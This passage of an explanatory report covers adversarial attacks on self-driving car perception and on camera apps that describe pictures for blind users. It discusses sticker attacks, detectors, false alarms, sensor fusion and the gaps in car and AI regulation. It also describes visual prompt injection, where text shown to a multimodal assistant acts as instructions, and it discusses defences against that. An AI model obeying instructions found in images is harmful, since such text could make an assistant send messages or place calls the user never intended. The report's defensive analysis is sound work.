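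Guarantees against stickers need a different approach, such as cutting the picture into narrow vertical bands, labelling each band separately and counting the votes. Suppose a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping bands, each 19 pixels wide. A sticker up to 32 pixels wide can touch at most 19 + 32 − 1 = 50 of them. If "stop sign" gets 150 votes and the next label gets 40, an attacker who switches 50 votes leaves the count at 100 to 90, so the label doesn't change. With 140 votes to 45, the attacker could win by 95 to 90.

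A narrow band shows little of the object, so this method tends to lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its guarantee also covers stickers only up to a set width in the picture. A sticker on a road sign looks four times as wide from 10 metres as from 40, so the guarantee could lapse as the car approaches. The method votes on one label for the whole picture, but a car needs boxes around several objects.

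### Covering or flagging suspicious regions

Another defence is to find the sticker and cover it. Software can look for areas with unusually dense, irregular detail, or cover one part of the picture at a time and check whether the label changes. With 36 positions for the cover, the second method needs 36 extra runs of the network per picture. Covering a sticker that hides a sign from the network may make the sign detectable again, but covering the word on a real stop sign may also change the label and raise a false alarm. Posters, graffiti and patterned clothing can be flagged too, and an attacker who knows about the defence can design a sticker that looks more ordinary.

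Consistency checks look for contradictions between pictures. For example, an object labelled "pedestrian" that moves at 50 km/h is probably something else. A car can also compare overlapping views from neighbouring cameras, or compare each frame with the one before. Sahu and colleagues point out that many such checks need the detector's boxes or labels, which an end-to-end driving network may not produce.

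Their detector, AD², therefore works directly on the camera images. For each moment it takes the pictures from three cameras and the three pictures from the previous frame, and turns each into a list of 64 numbers. One small transformer compares the cameras and another compares the two frames. The detector then labels the current frame as normal or as one of three attacks:

- Blur, as if sound waves had disturbed the sensors that stabilise the camera image.
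- Coloured strips, as if electromagnetic interference had distorted the signal from the camera.
- Small changes to pixel values that add objects which are not there.

The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 samples from the CARLA driving simulator and tested it on 4,450 from a different route. It labelled every test sample correctly, including all 1,780 normal ones. It has 1.1 million weights and processes a sample in 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

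The detector's perfect score applies only to the three kinds of attack it was trained on. Two methods that looked for anything unusual without having seen examples of the attacks labelled only about 40% of the samples correctly, which suggests that unfamiliar attacks are much harder to catch. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or radio signals, which is plausible for the first two attacks but not for the third, where the attacker edits pixel values directly.

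They did not test altered objects, such as a printed sign. This kind of check may well miss them, because a printed sign is really there and looks the same in every camera and frame.

### The false-alarm problem

A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames would raise 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds.

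Attacks are rare, so nearly all of a detector's alarms would be false. Suppose a car meets one ten-second attack in 1,000 hours of driving, and its detector checks 20 frames per second, flagging 99% of attacked frames and 1% of normal ones. It would raise 198 correct alarms and about 720,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 3,600 would be real.

Even AD²'s result doesn't rule out this problem. A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,780 independent trials could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean up to about 120 false alarms an hour. CyberDet, an older detector in the same test, wrongly flagged about 2.5% of normal frames, which would mean 1,800 an hour.

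A simple remedy is to wait for three flagged frames in a row before reacting. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate would produce only one false alarm about every 14 hours. But low sun could mislead the detector for a whole second and cause a false alarm anyway. The rule would also miss attacks that never affect three frames in a row. In the simulator, blurring only every eleventh frame cut the driving score of one driving program, Transfuser, from 100 to 36. Reacting to any two flagged frames within a second would catch this attack, but would raise more than 100 false alarms an hour even if errors were independent.

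How a car should respond to an alarm depends on how often the alarms are false. If it braked hard at every alarm, 100 false alarms an hour would be more dangerous than most attacks, and an attacker could stop the car just by triggering the detector. The car could safely slow down a little instead, or give the suspect camera less weight. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car, but they have not built one.

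Handing control to a person is a poor emergency response, because a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs longer than the usual second or two to react. A driverless car can ask a remote operator for help once it has stopped, but a Waymo car in Austin did this and still passed a school bus.

### Does sensor fusion protect a car?

Combining camera and lidar data (sensor fusion) protects against some attacks and makes others easier, depending on how the car responds when only one sensor detects an object. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 30% of the time and the lidar 10% of the time, independently, whether hiding an object or faking one. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an object, hiding a pedestrian means fooling both sensors, which works 3% of the time. Faking a pedestrian means fooling at least one, which works 37% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors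 detect an object, the two figures swap.

With a third sensor, the car can follow the majority. If the attacker can also fool the radar 10% of the time, hiding a real object and faking one would each succeed 6.4% of the time, compared with 30% for a car with only a camera. The gain shrinks if one trick affects several sensors at once, or if false lidar points appear to match a real object in the camera image.

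A vote also needs sensors that can detect the same feature. Lidar and radar can confirm that something solid is ahead, but they can't distinguish a red light from a green one and are little help with reading a speed limit. A detailed map may be a better second source for a stop sign, unless the sign is new or temporary.

The evidence on fusion inside a neural network is less encouraging. Sahu and colleagues attacked the camera images of two driving programs that combine cameras with lidar, Transfuser and Interfuser. They measured a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every camera frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47, even though the lidar data was untouched.

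A likely reason is that the networks learned from recordings in which the sensors agreed, so they did not learn to rely on the lidar when the camera fails. Training them with one sensor deliberately disturbed might help.

Interfuser also has a safety controller that limits what the network can do, and the researchers credit it for the smaller losses under most attacks. However, the controller made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the route when there was no attack. Interfuser scored higher under several weaker attacks than it did with no attack. Each figure comes from a single 1,130-metre route in one simulated town, so only the largest drops are reliable.

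Sensor fusion is still worthwhile when the car processes camera and lidar data separately and compares the results, because it can then slow down if they differ. When one network merges the data early, the car may never detect the difference.

### What suits a phone or glasses

Unlike a car, a camera assistant can ask its user for another photograph, though this takes time. In Garg and colleagues' test of product photographs, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the product in about 846 of 1,130 flawed pictures, so an app that asked for a new picture whenever it found a flaw would have asked unnecessarily about three-quarters of the time. It would do better to ask only when the flaw affects the answer, for example when the edge of the frame cuts off the dose on a medicine box. A second photograph from another angle may also defeat a computed pattern that fools the model from only one angle, but it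 doesn't help against a false label or an altered picture online.

An app can also flag uncertain results, as VIA-Agent did by hedging doubtful information. This helps more with accidental errors than with attacks. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misread altered digits with high confidence, so a low-confidence warning would rarely have appeared. Disagreement between unrelated models may be a better warning sign for altered pictures, since an alteration that fools one model often doesn't fool another.

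To defend against hostile text, an app can tell the model to treat words in the picture as content to report and never as instructions. This is easy to add, but the model still processes the app's instructions and the words in the picture together, so the rule can fail. Covering the writing before asking the model about anything else would be stronger, and it worked well in the sticky-note test by Westerhoff and colleagues. But an app can't do this when the user wants something read aloud, which is what blind people most often ask for. It could then read the words in a different voice, so the user can tell what came from the scene. The surest protection is to limit what a successful injection can do, for instance by asking the user to confirm before the assistant sends a message or places a call.

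Passing the question to a person is the strongest defence against an altered picture, because a change that misleads a model usually doesn't mislead people. Doing this for every question would be expensive, but an app could do it for the riskiest ones. In the two-week study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, questions about text or graphics made up 28% of the answerable questions but produced 44% of the false answers, so sending only those to a person could have prevented nearly half of the errors. The user would have to wait and show that person the text, which might be a letter or prescription, so the app should let the user choose whether to do it.

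## Which rules require these systems to withstand failure and attack?

Defences reduce accuracy, take computing time or cost money, so whether a company uses them depends partly on the law. In Europe and Japan, carmakers must show an approval authority that they manage the risk of hacking. But none of the main UN, EU or US rules appears to include a test of whether a car can cope with an altered road sign. Image-description apps face even fewer requirements.

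### Cybersecurity approval for cars

The main binding rule on car cybersecurity is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). A carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find, treat and monitor risks. It then needs approval for each type of vehicle, for which it must list the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the carmaker rated high.

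An annex to the regulation lists threats that every carmaker has to consider, such as false software updates. Two entries concern sensors. The first is interference with sensors, for which the annex lists security controls on systems with remote access. Those controls would not stop false light pulses aimed at a lidar. The second is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention road signs. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a stop sign does not touch any of these components.

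Carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could insist that they include altered signs. But if a carmaker leaves out altered signs or rates their risk low, the authority may never test for them. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority, Gao calls the regulation's coverage of attacks on sensors "somewhat limited". Gao finds similar gaps in the UN rules on automated lane keeping and the EU rules on fully automated vehicles.

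Many carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary engineering standard, to meet the regulation. Engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, given the time, expertise and equipment it needs. They combine the two ratings into a risk value and avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. An altered stop sign could cause severe harm, but engineers may give the attack a low risk value and accept the risk if they think few attackers could fool their detector. The standard does not list attacks that every car must withstand.

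### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the system or restrict its use, and then test for conditions they had not thought of. The standard addresses cases like Tesla's crashes in glare and dust.

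ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, so two stop signs that look much the same can fall under different standards. Ordinary graffiti is a foreseeable road condition and belongs under ISO 21448, while a pattern computed to fool a detector is an attack and belongs under ISO/SAE 21434. Tests with ordinary graffiti reveal little about computed patterns, because the effects of random changes on a detector mostly cancel out.

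ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It calls for developers to set measurable safety requirements for a trained network, check that the training data cover the conditions in which the car will drive, and keep monitoring the network after release. Robustness is among the properties they should consider. Like the other two ISO documents, it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it binding, and it does not prescribe a test with altered road signs.

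### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The same requirements appear in two documents. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, whose governments each decide what to adopt.

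Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It does not cover driver assistance, which has its own UN rules.

The manufacturer must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after sale. The rules rely more on these duties than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of reports from the negotiations.

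The published summaries mention no test against altered signs or deceived sensors. However, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the draft, authorities may demand demonstrations or extra tests. The comparison with a human driver could also help address these attacks, because people still read adversarial signs correctly. A manufacturer whose car failed to obey such a sign would struggle to argue that it matched a careful driver.

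Much will depend on how strict each authority is, and an approval from one country under Regulation 185 is valid in the others. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make companies report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant onboard computer. This might not cover altered signs, which deceive the car without breaking into any computer.

### Self-certification in the United States

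US carmakers don't need approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. A rule adopted in 2024 adds tests of automatic emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians, but none of those tests involves trying to deceive the system.

Tesla certified that its Cybercab met every applicable standard, although the car has no permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors, and put it into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, asking, among other things, how far Tesla had relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). An audit query is not a finding of wrongdoing (Protos, *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal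 audit*, 2026).

Two weeks later, Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reported that NHTSA had ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath by 30 September. The hardest request concerns a standard under which "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA has proposed changing that rule for automated vehicles, but the old one applies until it finishes the rulemaking. Zoox instead obtained a temporary exemption, which Protos says allows a company to sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. Tesla still extended the Cybercab service to Dallas in November.

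The reported requests concern pedals, mirrors, displays and similar equipment, so Tesla could satisfy all of them without showing NHTSA how well its cameras detect pedestrians or withstand attacks.

NHTSA mostly finds recognition failures after cars are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to renew this requirement for three years with a lighter reporting burden. The agency can also investigate any defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if no standard covers it, and the Tesla visibility investigation relies on that authority.

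A defect can lead to a recall even if it has not caused a crash. In 2015, for example, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. NHTSA could probably treat a car's failure to detect altered signs as a defect, though it does not appear to have done so. In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA tells manufacturers to consider road-sign modification, lidar spoofing and camera blinding. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027.

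### What the EU's AI Act leaves to vehicle law

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to resist adversarial examples. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article sets no minimum score and does not specify which attacks to test against.

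Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also does not apply directly to cars. Article 2 leaves AI safety components in vehicles to type-approval law, the EU's system of approval before sale. However, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles, so Article 15 could apply to cars later. For now, the EU's rules on fully automated vehicles combine performance tests with the manufacturer's own safety documentation, according to a recital published on EUR-Lex.

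Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices. Article 15 does not become directly binding on carmakers on either date.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include describing pictures for a blind person. An app that infers people's emotions from their faces could count as high-risk, but one that only mentions a smile probably would not. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing. That testing is meant to find large-scale risks to society, so a developer could comply without checking whether a sticky note changes the description of a medicine box.

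### Which laws cover image-description tools?

**Medical device law** seems to fit assistive vision products, because the EU definition includes products intended to compensate for a disability. But whether a product counts depends largely on the maker's stated purpose, and Google states that Guided Vision is not a medical device. Being classified as one might change little. US rules put electronic aids that turn images into sound for blind people in the lowest risk class, and makers generally need no clearance before sale.

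Accessibility law mostly governs whether disabled people can use a product or service. The European Accessibility Act, for example, covers smartphones and online shops but sets no accuracy standard for image descriptions. Regulating the object can also be more useful than regulating the app. EU law requires medicine packaging to show the medicine's name in braille, which a blind person can read without a camera.

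**Consumer law** is stricter about what companies promise. In the EU, an app must do what its contract and advertising lead a buyer to expect, and this can apply even if the user provides personal data instead of money. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. In 2025 it ordered accessiBe, which sells an AI tool for making websites accessible, to pay $1 million over claims about what the tool could do. A company that advertises safe independent travel while its terms warn against relying on the product takes a similar risk.

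**Data protection law** covers the photographs that people take with assistive apps. A provider in the EU needs a legal basis to process them, must keep them secure and faces stricter rules for health information. These duties do little to protect users from recognition errors, such as an app misreading a cooking time.

### Who pays when a description is wrong?

The user usually bears the loss first. If an app misreads an account number and the user sends €500 to a stranger, the user has to recover the money from the recipient, the bank or the app's maker. A disclaimer against relying on the app's answers makes a claim against the maker harder, though consumer law limits the liability a disclaimer can exclude.

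Claims for physical injury have better prospects in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, and a company cannot exclude this liability in its terms. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users. The directive does not cover purely financial losses such as the €500.

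It is unsettled whether a wrong description is a software defect or just wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was injured, but the court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A US appeals court reached a similar result in 1991, when two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. That court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too.

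An app that reads labels is arguably closer to the chart, because its maker designed it to give answers that users will act on. Even so, the user has to show what the app said, which may be impossible without the photograph and the reply. The new directive helps a little, because it lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse.

### Should adversarial testing be compulsory?

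Supporters of compulsory testing can point to the car on the parking roof that missed certain altered stop signs every time, a flaw a buyer could not have discovered. Letting manufacturers choose the tests is also risky, since several published defences looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

Critics can reply that no publicly known crash has been traced to an altered sign, whereas people have died in crashes involving poor visibility and stopped vehicles. Testing for attacks could take engineers away from those problems. Manufacturers might also train their networks to pass the official test, which could leave them weak against other attacks. AdvXL, for instance, did much worse against a kind of attack it was not trained on. Hardening a network can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a badly designed rule could cause more accidents than it prevents.

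A small test can also miss a weakness. Two of the six attacks on the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition worked. An authority that picked three of the six at random would have had a one in five chance of missing both and passing the car.

These objections are strongest against a fixed test of the recognition network alone. An authority could instead test the whole vehicle with altered signs and false sensor signals that it changes regularly and does not publish. It could fail a car only if the car then behaved dangerously, and run the ordinary safety tests on the same software. A manufacturer could pass by adding a map or a second sensor, without making the network less accurate. Regulation 185 reportedly lets authorities ask for extra tests, so they may be able to start without a new law.

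Compulsory attack tests are harder to justify for most image-description apps. Many developers are small, and accidental errors are already common, so publishing error rates on blurred and badly framed photographs would probably help blind users more. Assistants that can send messages or place calls are an exception, because a failure could do more damage than a wrong description and a tester can check for visual prompt injection by holding a written note in front of the camera.
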